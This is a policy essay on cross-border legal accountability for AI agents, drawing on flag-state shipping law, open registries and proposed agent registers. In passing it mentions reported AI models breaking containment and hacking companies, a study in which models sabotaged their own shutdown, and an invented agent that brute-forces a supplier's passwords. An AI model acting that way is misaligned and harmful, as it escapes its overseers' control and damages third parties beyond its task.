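# Holding autonomous AI agents accountable across and outside jurisdictions

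## When does an AI agent fall outside the reach of the law?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on other systems, with little or no human approval of each step. A program that reads an inbox, sends replies and pays for a flight is an agent, while a chatbot that only drafts an email is not. Because agents work over the internet, a person in one country can start an agent that does damage in another within minutes, but police and courts work mostly inside national borders. States faced a similar problem with ships and later with satellites, and responded with public registers, port inspections, compulsory insurance and rules that make governments pay for damage by privately owned spacecraft. How much these measures would help with AI agents depends on what goes wrong when an agent causes harm across a border.

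### Who stands behind an agent

Definitions of an agent vary, but the working ones are similar. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 widely used products as of the end of 2025. To qualify, a product had to pursue a broad goal without step-by-step instructions, reliably make at least three calls to other software on its own, and be able to change things on a computer. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in 2026, covers consumer programs that plan, act and use tools to finish a task, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

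Four parties usually stand behind an agent. The developer is the organisation that trained the underlying model. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent to work and can stop it. The host owns the computers the agent runs on, and the user makes the request the agent carries out. One party can fill several roles. A shopkeeper who starts an agent to reorder stock is both operator and user, but when a bank offers an agent to its customers, the bank is the operator and the customers are the users. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines a user as "an entity, human or AI" that issues the first request, and when several agents work together, the user is commonly another agent. Each running copy of an agent is an instance, and thousands of instances can share one model.

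These layers blur responsibility even among legitimate businesses. HubSpot, an American business software company, lets its customers build agents from templates, and those agents run on OpenAI's models. The customer cannot inspect the model, and HubSpot cannot foresee every way customers will use it. Staufer and colleagues conclude that no single party bears clear responsibility in such arrangements. Of the 30 products, companies incorporated in the United States made 21 and Chinese companies made five; the remaining four came from Germany, Norway and the Cayman Islands. The firms that sell agents are therefore concentrated in a few jurisdictions, but the customers who deploy them can be anywhere.

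### Three ways in which accountability fails

Sometimes nobody can establish whose agent acted. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household in 2030 that accepts its AI assistant's offer to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and no company recognises the one that approved the routing. Existing agents can also be hard to identify. Only seven of the 30 products in the *Index* published stable technical details that a website could use to verify them, and six presented themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser.

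In other cases the victim knows who is responsible, but that party is outside the state's enforcement jurisdiction (its power to seize, detain, arrest or compel), which normally ends at the border. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* gives the example of an agent whose creator is in North Korea.

A court may also be able to reach the responsible party but find that it has no money. Pearson gives the example of a shell corporation that formally owns the agent and is easy to trace, but has no assets to pay a claim. Agents probably make this more common. A business that could do millions of dollars of damage used to need premises, staff and equipment, all of which a creditor could pursue, whereas an operator can now do that much damage with a laptop and a cloud account, and may own almost nothing.

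These failures should be distinguished because they need different remedies. A register of agents helps a victim who doesn't know whom to sue, but not one whose defendant is abroad and beyond the court's reach. Insurance can cover a defendant who has no money, but only once someone has found the right policy and an insurer whom a court can compel to pay. The failures also arise in sequence, so fixing one often only exposes the next.

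Some operators will deliberately set up AI agents so that they can't be traced to an owner, for instance to avoid tax or regulation. Fagan (2026) calls this "strategic ownership dissolution." An agent can also end up without an operator by accident, if it earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies.

The best-known incidents so far are easier to deal with than the three failures described above. In August 2026, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken containment and hacked other companies, and that it was unclear who was legally liable. Yet both developers were known, wealthy and within reach of American courts. Unclear liability rules are a serious problem, but one country's courts and legislature can fix them, whereas even a perfect liability statute would not fix the three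 failures.

### Making law for conduct abroad, and enforcing it there

International lawyers separate a state's power to make rules (prescriptive jurisdiction) from its power to compel obedience to them (enforcement jurisdiction). Prescriptive jurisdiction is broad. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists six traditional grounds on which a state may regulate, and three matter most for agents: the conduct took place on the state's territory, it had substantial effects there, or the person responsible is a national or resident. The European Union's data protection law, for example, covers companies outside Europe that process the data of people in the EU. Several states can have valid grounds to regulate the same act, and customary international law has no rule for deciding which state takes priority.

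The second power hardly extends beyond a state's own territory. The leading authority is a case about a collision on the high seas in August 1926 between the French steamer *Lotus* and a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, in which eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested and tried the French officer of the watch. France objected, and in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice found for Turkey. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024) explains that the court saw no general ban on a state applying its laws to acts outside its territory, but held that without a permissive rule a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State".

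The first half of that ruling has since weakened, and states now accept that they need some link to the foreign conduct they regulate. The second half still holds, and a state needs another state's consent to enforce its law there. Turkey could try the officer because his ship had come into a Turkish port. If the *Lotus* had turned back to Marseille, Turkish law might still have applied to him, but Turkey could not have arrested him there without France's consent.

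Computing makes it harder to tie an act to one country. Van Benthem and colleagues point out that a company can split its data processing among servers in several countries, or choose a location for its lenient laws. States have therefore come to rely less on where an act began and more on where its results appeared. This helps victims of AI agents, because their own country's law will usually apply, but it doesn't give that country anyone to arrest.

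### An invented case in four countries

The following case is invented, and the later sections return to it.

A two-person firm in country A resells industrial pumps. It rents a model from a developer in country B and runs it as an agent on servers hired from a host in country C. The firm tells the agent to find the cheapest pumps each morning. One night the agent, looking for trade prices, tries thousands of passwords on the ordering system of a wholesaler in country D. The system locks and stays down for nine days, and the wholesaler loses $2 million in sales. The firm has $40,000 in assets.

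All four states have some ground for applying their law. What each can do about it at home is another matter.

| State | Ground for applying its law | What it can seize or compel at home |
|---|---|---|
| A (operator) | The firm is resident there and gave the instruction there | The firm, its records and its $40,000 |
| B (developer) | The developer is resident there | The developer, its money and its control over the model licence |
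| C (host) | The agent ran on servers there | The host, its customer records and the running instance |
| D (victim) | The damage occurred there | The wholesaler's own logs |

The state with the strongest interest in the case has the fewest assets it can seize. If the wholesaler sues for damages, the court will use its own choice-of-law rules to decide which law applies. In many countries, those rules select the law of the place where the damage occurred, so the law of D probably governs. The wholesaler's difficulties begin after the applicable law is settled.

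The wholesaler's logs show only internet addresses belonging to the host in C. The host knows which customer was using them, but police in D cannot order a company in C to hand over its records, so they have to ask C for help. If C refuses, or takes so long that the host has deleted the records, the wholesaler never learns whom to sue because the records were in another country.

Even if C does help and the wholesaler wins its suit against the firm in D, it must then ask the courts of A to recognise the judgment. If they refuse, the wholesaler knows who owes it money but cannot collect. If they agree, it recovers at most two cents for every dollar it lost.

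The developer in B could pay the whole sum. If it also has offices or bank accounts in D, the courts there could seize them without B's help. But the wholesaler would first have to show that the developer is liable for what a customer's agent did, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that gaps in liability are most serious for model developers. The host has a similar defence because it only rented out computers, and being in C also makes it harder to reach. The host still matters because it has the customer's name and can switch the agent off.

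The claim would stall at a different point if the facts were slightly different. If the firm had used a model with open weights (files that anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement), the developer would have no licence to withdraw. If the firm had paid the host under a false name, C's help would not advance the claim.

### Why ships and space objects are useful comparisons

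Registration ties ships and space objects to a state even when they are outside any state's territory. Merchant ships are privately managed and spend much of their working lives on the high seas, where the law of the state that registered them, called the flag state, governs them. Private companies also operate many space objects, and the state that registers an object keeps jurisdiction over it in orbit.

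The owners of AI agents, like shipowners, can be hard to reach. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) note that ships can do immense harm while their owners are usually far away, and may be foreign nationals or hidden behind shell companies in uncooperative countries. Maritime law therefore lets a claimant sue the ship itself, and a court can arrest the vessel and sell it to pay the claim. They suggest that courts could similarly seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its core software.

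Seizing an agent's funds would work if it has any, but arresting software would be much less effective than arresting a ship. An agent can run as many identical copies at once, so a court that stops one may leave a hundred others running. An agent also has no single location. According to Arbel and colleagues, even one conversation with a language model can jump between chips around the world, so an inspector has no obvious place to inspect. A ship is worth millions, so its owner will usually pay to get it back, but an operator who loses one instance of an agent can start another for the price of some computer time. Kolt (2026) adds that monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

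These differences apply much less to an agent's suppliers than to the agent itself. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined depended on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. An agent with no fixed location may still depend constantly on firms that have one, including data centres with street addresses and payment companies that can lose their licences.

### Four conditions for a chokepoint

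A chokepoint is a place or service that many must use and that someone can close to rule-breakers. Ports are the classic example. Broughel's *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* describes a proposal that puts the legal duty on the businesses an AI agent must deal with, such as computing and payment companies. An unregistered agent would be treated like a ship without a flag, and any compliant provider could turn it away.

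Whether that would work depends on the chokepoint. Four conditions have to hold together:

1. Violators must pass it.
2. The keeper can recognise them there.
3. The keeper has both the power and a reason to refuse them.
4. Refusal costs violators more than compliance would.

A port can meet all of them. Cargo has to come ashore somewhere, and an inspector can board the ship and read its papers. The port's government has enforcement jurisdiction over ships in port, which is how Turkey could arrest an officer of the *Lotus* after the ship reached Constantinople. It also has its own coastline to protect. Detaining a ship costs the owner money every day.

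The possible gatekeepers in the invented case do worse. Banks in D fail the first condition because the firm in A never needed an account there. The wholesaler's website fails the second if the agent looks like a person using Chrome. The host in C could refuse the firm but has little reason to, because the firm pays its bills and the damage happened in another country. Even if the host did close the account, the firm might move to a competitor the same afternoon.

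Regulators sometimes overlook that they can meet the last condition in two ways. They can make refusal more damaging to an operator, for example by getting many hosts to turn that operator away, or they can make compliance easy. A free register that takes ten minutes to join needs much less enforcement than one that requires a lawyer and a large deposit. Somebody at the chokepoint must still check the register, and a false entry must be harder to obtain than a true one.

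## How did open registries loosen the tie between a ship and the state that answers for it?

The flag state, whose law governs a ship on the high seas, must also answer for how the ship is run. In most cases, the flag state used to be the owner's country. Most of the world's tonnage is now registered in a different country, which the owner can freely choose and later leave.

### Why a ship needs a nationality

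The high seas belong to no state, so a ship there comes under a country's law only through its nationality. *Flag States* (Barnes, 2015) dates this arrangement to the seventeenth century, when states came to accept that the seas were free to all and that each ship was under the sole jurisdiction of its flag state. Owners need a flag because any state may exercise jurisdiction over a ship without a nationality.

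The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a treaty of 1982, sets out the modern version in three articles:

- Article 91 leaves each state to fix its own conditions for granting nationality to ships, but adds that a "genuine link" must exist between the ship and the state.
- Article 92 allows a ship only one flag at a time and gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas.
- Article 94 lists the flag state's duties. It must keep a register and effectively control "administrative, technical and social matters" on its ships, which include seaworthiness, crew training and working conditions.

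Exclusive jurisdiction means that a warship must normally leave a foreign merchant ship alone on the high seas. But a warship may board a ship that it suspects of piracy, slave trading, unauthorised broadcasting or having no nationality, and a coastal state may chase a ship out to sea for breaking the law in coastal waters. If the hull is unsafe or the owner has stopped paying the crew, however, other states need the flag state's permission to step in. Treaties later reversed the result of the *Lotus* case, so that only the flag state or the accused officer's own country may prosecute after a collision on the high seas. The flag state's jurisdiction stops being exclusive when the ship enters a foreign port.

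### How owners came to choose their flags

Shipowners have used foreign flags for centuries. *The Notion of Sovereignty in Relation to Flag States* (Spiegel, 2021) gives the example of ships that registered under the Spanish flag to enter the West Indies trade, which Spain monopolised. In a 1905 arbitration, Britain accused France of sheltering slave traders by granting its flag to dhows (Arab sailing vessels) from Muscat. The arbitrators held that every sovereign state may decide who flies its flag and on what terms. Spiegel treats that ruling as the legal basis for open registries, national registers that accept foreign-owned ships and that critics call flags of convenience.

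The modern use of open registries began in the 1920s, when American owners moved ships to the registers of Panama and Honduras. Some wanted to avoid new American social legislation, and others wanted to serve their passengers alcohol during Prohibition. During the Second World War the US government encouraged the practice because the Neutrality Act kept American-flagged ships out of war zones, while ships under the Panamanian flag could still carry weapons to Britain. After the war Liberia joined Panama and Honduras, and all three attracted owners with low taxes and light regulation.

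The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a group of trade unions, began its campaign against flags of convenience in 1948, according to Lloyd's List's *Why governments are turning up the heat on flag states*. It objected mainly that owners could escape their own countries' labour laws by changing flags, and then hire crews anywhere at lower wages. The unions also argued that nobody could be made to answer for accidents. The ITF cites the *Erika*, a tanker under the Maltese flag that sank off France in 1999. Investigators could not trace the owner, who eventually came forward voluntarily, and Malta bore no share of the responsibility. The campaign did not stop owners from changing flags, but it did win money for seafarers through what amounts to an annual levy of $250 per seafarer, paid into a union-run welfare fund.

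### Who saves and who earns

Changing flags could save a shipowner a lot of money. Spiegel cites 1982 figures from the oil company Exxon, which put the yearly cost of running a tanker with a crew of 28 at $2.5 million under the American flag and $560,000 under the Philippine flag. The Philippines was not one of the main open registries, so the figures are only a rough guide to what an owner saved by registering in Liberia or Panama.

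The flag state earns a registration fee and an annual charge based on the ship's tonnage. Many governments hire a private company to run the registry and share the income with it. Lloyd's List reports that William Gallagher of the private company IRI has led the Marshall Islands registry for more than 25 years. Many such registries have their main offices in large shipping centres far from the flag state. Lloyd's List, which has long defended owners' freedom to choose a flag, believes that far more of the money ends up in private accounts than in public services.

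A government can earn very little from its registry. The Cook Islands had one of the world's fastest-growing registries in 2024, when about 50 ageing tankers in the Russian trade joined it, yet the country expected only NZ$66,000 a year from it. A government that earns so little has almost nothing to spend on supervising ships, while a company paid by the ship or the ton has a strong incentive to register more of them.

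### The genuine link, 1956 to 1986

The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts treaties, tried to tighten the tie between ship and state in its draft articles of 1956. The articles left states free to set their own conditions for registration, but made other states' recognition of a ship's nationality depend on a genuine link between the ship and its flag state. The International Court of Justice had recently applied a similar idea to people in the *Nottebohm* case, holding that a state could not insist that others recognise its grant of citizenship unless the person had a genuine connection to that state.

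The Commission did not define the link. Traditional maritime countries usually required local owners or local crews, but their rules differed too much for the Commission to derive a common standard. Under the draft, an owner with no real connection to Panama still risked other countries refusing to accept the ship as Panamanian.

The 1958 Geneva conference removed the threat that other states could refuse to recognize a ship's nationality if it had no genuine link to its flag state. A committee voted to keep the clause on recognition, but two weeks later the full conference deleted it on a proposal from El Salvador, which thought it infringed state sovereignty. The resulting Convention on the High Seas required a genuine link and effective control by the flag state, but set no consequence for a missing link. The 1982 Convention repeated the link requirement in Article 91 and moved the duty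 of control to Article 94, again without setting a consequence.

Opponents of open registries then tried to fill this gap with a separate treaty. The secretariat of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, had wanted to go further and abolish open registries. *An End to Convenience Flags?* reported that the secretariat called for a freeze on existing open registers, a ban on new ones and a gradual phase-out of their fleets. The secretariat pointed out that developing countries exported 61% of the world's seaborne cargo but owned less than 8% of its ships.

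In 1986 states agreed to a much weaker measure, the UN Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships. It covered the role of the flag state's nationals as part-owners, crew and managers of shipowning companies, which would have partly defined the genuine link. But Barnes finds the conditions so open-ended that they would not restrict a state's right to register ships even if the treaty were in force. The treaty has never taken effect because it has not met its threshold of 40 member states with a quarter of the world's tonnage. Governments have shown no more interest in binding rules since. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) describes work at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, on non-binding registration guidelines.

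### What the *Saiga* case decided

*Navire SAIGA (No. 2)*, a 1999 judgment of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), shows how many countries one ordinary ship could involve. The *Saiga* was a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. A company in Cyprus owned it, a firm in Glasgow managed it and another in Geneva had chartered it. The captain and crew were Ukrainian. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a Caribbean state, had provisionally registered the ship in March 1997.

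On 28 October 1997, Guinean patrol boats seized the ship, a day after it had refuelled three fishing vessels about 22 nautical miles from a Guinean island. A court in Conakry convicted the captain of smuggling, fined him more than 15 billion Guinean francs and ordered the confiscation of the ship and its cargo. The prosecutor's summons also named Saint Vincent as liable for damages, so Guinea was trying to make the flag state pay for what a ship on its register had done.

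Saint Vincent took Guinea to the tribunal. Guinea replied that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality, because Saint Vincent had no jurisdiction over the owner or the operator and so could not carry out its duties as flag state. If the tribunal had accepted this argument, Saint Vincent could not have brought the claim.

The tribunal rejected the argument in July 1999. It reasoned that Article 91 requires a genuine link but gives other states no right to withhold recognition when they think the link is missing. The drafting history supported this reading, since the 1956 draft had tied recognition to the link and the 1958 conference removed those words. The tribunal also cited Article 94, under which a state that has clear grounds to suspect a flag state of neglecting its ships may report the facts to that flag state, which must investigate and, if appropriate, take action. The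 tribunal concluded that the requirement of a genuine link is meant to make flag states carry out their duties better, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a registration. It also found that Guinea had acted unlawfully and ordered it to pay compensation.

The facts were not ideal for such a broad ruling. The tribunal's president, Thomas Mensah, voted with the majority despite "serious doubts" about whether the *Saiga* was properly registered when Guinea seized it, according to an ITLOS press release (1999). But the tribunal confirmed its reading of the genuine link in 2014, in the *Virginia G* case. Barnes observes that the link has in effect become the same as the duty to control ships, which a court judges on the facts.

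The result was reasonable, because if any coastal state could decide for itself that a ship's link to its flag was not genuine, most of the world's merchant fleet would be open to seizure. But it means that a state with proof of a flag state's neglect has to send that proof to the neglectful state. Barnes notes that a persistently careless flag state may still be responsible under general international law, but another government would have to bring that claim. Some lawyers argue that states may nevertheless refuse to recognise a flag in extreme cases, and the shadow fleet has revived this argument.

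### How much of the fleet uses open registries

Published estimates of open registries' share of the world fleet range from about 45% to 75%, mostly because they count different things. *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* (2025), from the German shipping research institute ISL, measures that share directly. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) gives figures for the largest flags, and its 2025 *Review* compares flags with owners' home countries. All shares below are of deadweight tonnage, the weight that ships can carry.

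| Share of world tonnage | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 45% | Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, January 2026 | UNCTAD |
| 55% | The ten largest open registries, 2025 | ISL |
| 58% | The five largest registries of any kind, January 2026 | UNCTAD |
| 70% | All ships under a flag other than that of the owner's country, January 2025 | UNCTAD |

ISL's 55% is the best estimate, though it is slightly low because it omits the smaller open registries. The share may not have changed much in years. UNCTAD's *Structure, Ownership and Registration of the World Fleet* reports that ten major open and international registries held 54% in 2009.

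*The Responsibility of the Flag State for Beneficially Owned Vessels* (Benchekroun and Taissir, 2026) mistakenly applies another common figure, 46.5%, to flags of convenience in general and credits UNCTAD. In *UNCTAD: The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World*, a republished version of UNCTAD's text, that figure covers only Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. UNCTAD's own chapter now gives 45.1% for those three in January 2025, which matches the sum of their separate shares.

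The 70% figure is sound, but it measures the use of foreign flags rather than open registries. It includes any ship with a foreign flag, even if the register isn't an open one, and leaves out ships in open registries whose owners are local. It is the better measure of how often a ship and its owner belong to different countries. Greek owners, for example, control more tonnage than those of any other country, and 88% of it flies a foreign flag.

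### Is there a race to the bottom?

The US Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates America's seaborne trade, opened an inquiry into flags of convenience in May 2025. One of its commissioners, Rebecca Dye, told Congress that there had been "a race to the bottom" among flag states (MarineLink, 2025). This is plausible because an owner who dislikes a new rule can move the ship to another register, so a country that tightens its standards loses fees to one that doesn't.

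Something like this has happened with taxes and wages. European owners control about 36% of the world fleet, but ISL finds that only 16% of the fleet flies a European flag. Denmark and Norway now supplement their ordinary registers with international ones that offer easier terms to owners who might otherwise leave.

The most popular flags do not have the worst safety records, which suggests that competition between registries has not driven safety standards all the way down. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the International Chamber of Shipping, which grades flag states on 19 criteria such as port inspection results and treaties ratified, found at most one possible weakness each for the popular flags of the Marshall Islands, Liberia, Panama, Malta and the Bahamas. Greece and Japan did no better. The Chamber represents shipowners and so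 has an interest in a favourable verdict, but inspection results and ratifications are public. Tanzania, Cameroon, Comoros, Palau, and St Kitts and Nevis, which have much smaller registries, have the worst records for abandoned seafarers.

Panama has even given up business to improve its record. It removed ships in the Iranian shadow fleet from its registry. It also set age limits for some new entries after finding that certain types of ship over 15 years old accounted for more than 70% of the detentions of its ships in foreign ports. According to UNCTAD, Panama's tonnage fell from 371 million in January 2025 to 350 million a year later, though some owners may have left for other reasons.

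The one serious blot on the Marshall Islands' record is the *Deepwater Horizon*, a drilling rig under its flag that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 and killed 11 people. The registry had left inspection to an outside contractor, and Spiegel cites reports that the checks were less strict than American practice required. But one accident can't settle the matter, and the *Exxon Valdez*, which caused a notorious oil spill in Alaska in 1989, was registered in the United States.

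Louis Sola, then chairman of the Federal Maritime Commission, argued in *Statement of Chairman Louis E. Sola on FMC Investigation* that unscrupulous owners often seek out registries that care little about compliance. This narrower claim fits the evidence better. Registries can make money from the owner of a new $100 million ship, who wants a flag that won't invite extra inspections in port, or from the owner of a 25-year-old tanker, who may want a registry that asks no questions.

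### Willingness, size and ownership

In 1970 a British committee under Lord Rochdale listed six features of a flag of convenience, the last being that the country had neither the power nor the wish to control its shipping companies. Critics long concentrated on the lack of power. The Marshall Islands has shown that a small country can supervise a large fleet without the ports, worldwide consulates and navy that these critics assumed a serious flag state needed. It can work through a few offices in shipping centres and through classification societies, the private bodies that survey ships and certify that they meet technical standards. It can also remove a bad ship from its register.

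The registered owner's nationality is an equally poor guide to who controls a ship. Benchekroun and Taissir describe trawlers that fished illegally off Ghana under the Ghanaian flag. The register named local companies as their owners, but a Chinese company, Dalian Mengxin, was behind them. Ghana fined the ships, but the penalties reached only the registered owners. Requiring local owners can therefore produce front companies without giving the flag state more control.

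A state's wish to control its registry explains some differences that size and ownership can't. In 2018, Gabon authorised Intershipping Services, a company in the United Arab Emirates, to run its registry. By 2024 the shadow fleet had made it the world's fastest-growing registry by tonnage, and the company appeared to carry on even after the EU and Britain sanctioned it in July 2025. Comoros, a smaller and poorer country that had also attracted shadow-fleet ships, withdrew its private operators' authority and had the government issue all certificates.

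A state's willingness to police its ships is harder to prove than ownership or size. A registry that suddenly takes on dozens of old tankers is suspicious, but the responsible ministers may not know what the contractor running it has been doing until a foreign government tells them. Their response once they know is better evidence. They can strike the ships off or let another state inspect them, and small size is a weak excuse for a government that repeatedly does neither.

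## What would it mean to register an AI agent?

Anyone who wants to register AI agents must first decide what a single entry stands for. It could be the model, the instance (one running copy), the operator, or a legal entity set up to own the agent. The choice arises because an agent has no equivalent of the hull listed in a ship registry, which remains one object that an inspector can visit even if its name, owner and flag change.

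### Model, instance, operator or company

An operator can copy an agent, fork it (copy it and then change the copy) or update it with a new model or new instructions. How much work this makes for the registrar depends on the unit of registration.

| Unit of registration | Copying | Forking | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One entry covers every copy | The altered model needs a new entry | Each new version needs a new or amended entry |
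| Instance | Every copy needs an entry | Every fork needs an entry | Someone must decide whether it is still the same instance |
| Operator | No change | No change, unless someone else runs the fork | No change, apart from details listed under the operator |
| Owning entity | No change while the entity owns the copies | A fork that someone else takes away falls outside the entry | No change |

A register of models would be short, since few companies train the models that most agents run on. But thousands of operators can share one model. In the invented case, the wholesaler would learn from the entry who the developer in country B is, but nothing about the pump reseller in country A. The register would also miss many privately made forks of open-weight models.

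Instances of an AI agent are too numerous and short-lived to register individually. Arbel and colleagues point to Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task. Many such instances disappear when the task ends, probably before a registrar could approve an entry. Hosts can still log the instances they run, which would help an investigator afterwards. But someone who wants to check an agent before dealing with it needs something more permanent.

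An agent may receive a new model, new instructions and new memories, and no single change obviously ends the old agent. This resembles the puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one until none of the originals remain. A registrar can adopt a rule for which updates require a new registration without solving the puzzle. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to repeat their conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Any such rule will produce some arbitrary results, but companies can follow it.

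For most purposes the operator is the best unit to register. The pump reseller remains the same company whether it runs one copy or five hundred, and whichever model it rents next month. A victim can also sue it. The registrar could list the agents and their models under the firm's name and require the firm to keep the list current. The main weakness, as the trawlers off Ghana showed, is that the registered name may belong to a front company.

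Arbel and colleagues argue that identifying the humans behind AI agents will not be enough. They call the link between an AI's action and a human "thin" identity. "Thick" identity means sorting AI systems into stable units that each pursue coherent goals. Agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews, so penalizing the owner may not change what the agent does. Penalizing the agent might, but only if the penalty falls on the right one. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will willingly take the blame for both.

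### Three designs for a register

One proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could own property, sign contracts and be sued, but AI systems would run it. The law would require identifiable human owners, who would give a digital certificate to an AI manager. The manager could pass narrower permissions to other AI systems, and only acts carrying the certificate would legally count as the A-corp's own. The public record would connect the certificate to the company and its human owners, and the entry would stay the same as AI instances were started or shut down.

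The A-corp's assets are supposed to provide the thick identity. Agents need computing power for almost any goal, so an AI manager has a reason to keep the company's funds away from AI systems with different goals. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that delegate carelessly to run out of money, and the survivors to act as coherent units that take precautions against lawsuits.

The evidence for this prediction is indirect. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. These models did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models treat the survival of a copy as relevant to their goals, but the models may simply have been responding to a more dramatic prompt. The experiment also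 did not test whether an AI manager would look after a company's money.

The certificate would work well for contracts and payments, because the other side can insist on seeing it. It would do less for the wholesaler in country D, because an agent doesn't need to show a certificate to guess passwords. Investigators would still have to ask the host who paid for the computers. Also, unless the law sets a minimum level of assets or insurance, an operator could put each risky job into a new A-corp with $100 in its account.

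In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) instead propose treating the agent as a kind of property. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, published in November 2026, would enter each AI system on an independent register as a "legal object" tied to at least one identified legal person (a human or an organisation). The entry would come with a legal document, written partly in code, that sets out what the agent may do. Software would check the agent's actions against that document as they happen, taking account of current legislation and court decisions. Revoking the document would end the agent's authority.

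They complain that existing technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. A register that recorded an agent's authority as well as its name would help in the invented case. The reseller's document could have allowed the agent to read prices but forbidden it to log in to other companies' systems, and the check might have blocked the first password attempt.

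That assumes the agent could reach the internet only through the check. Someone would also have to decide which of four countries' laws the software should apply. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and they leave open how the register would be governed. Gabon's experience with a contractor-run ship registry suggests that governance will matter at least as much as the technical design.

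Either system would require a lot of paperwork from someone whose agent books restaurant tables. Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, proposes tiered registration in *Agents, Inc.* (2026). Tiers are sensible, but much depends on how a legislature defines them. What an agent can do, such as spend money or change records in other people's systems, is a better test than the size of its model. A small model with access to a bank account can do more damage than a large one without it. If the tiers are based on spending limits, operators might split a large budget among many agents that each stay under the limit. A registrar could prevent most of this by adding up the budgets of all an operator's agents, which is another reason to register operators.

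### Estonia's agent code

In June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, announced plans to give AI agents official digital identities. According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, the purpose was to make clear "who is acting on whose behalf with what rights". A person or company could let an agent view data but not make payments, or pay only up to a set limit. At present, people who want an agent's help may have to give it all the access they have themselves.

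Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, explains in *Built for Delegation* (2026) that the plan confers no legal personhood and only extends Estonia's existing arrangements for delegating authority online. Some of the press had wrongly taken it to mean that Estonia was about to give software legal rights.

The economy ministry allowed 12 days for consultation on the draft law, and practitioners, public bodies and lawyers had already criticised it by 19 October, according to the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026). The government's first version would have let people and companies register several agents each, but Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reported that only individuals would be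 able to register at first, with one agent each. A shared register would link the code to the person, so the authorities could check on whose behalf an agent was acting.

Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's online government, sent 11 pages of comments calling the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous if adopted as written. Arne Ansper, a development manager at the company, said that registration alone would not make an agent secure. An agent would also have to prove its identity and sign documents about as securely as a person does with the national identity card. If an agent were less secure than that and its user gave it broad powers, the scheme could make Estonia's digital services less secure overall.

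This objection is serious, because an impostor can copy a code that has no authentication. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet nevertheless approved a bill on 12 November. The bill would amend the Public Information Act, but parliament must still decide whether to pass it.

Starting with individuals is a cautious way to test the system, but it leaves out many of the operators most likely to cause large losses abroad. The pump reseller, for example, could not register its agent. The limit of one agent per person also raises again the question of what counts as one agent, since officials will have to decide whether a code covers the sub-agents that a registered agent starts.

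### China's identity codes

China already issues identity codes to AI agents. On 26 June 2026, its market regulator released seven national standards on how agents connect with one another, according to Cao (2026), *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. Two of the standards deal with identity codes and identity management, and the others cover matters such as how agents describe their abilities, find each other and use tools. At a ceremony in Beijing in July, the organisers distributed the first codes, more than 2,000, to agents in key industries, according to 蔡 (2026), *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*.

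State television described a unified identity framework for all agents, but the standards are voluntary guidance. Their appeal is largely commercial. Agents from different Chinese suppliers often cannot work together, and common standards should reduce development costs and let companies launch products sooner. If companies adopt the codes to make their agents compatible, investigators will also get a traceable identity for each agent. This commercial incentive may fill a register more reliably than asking companies to sign up for the sake of accountability.

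### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU registers products. Under the AI Act of 2024, a provider must enter itself and its high-risk system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. Anyone can read most of the database, though systems for policing and border control go in a restricted section. A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it. This helps cross-border enforcement because it gives European regulators someone within their jurisdiction.

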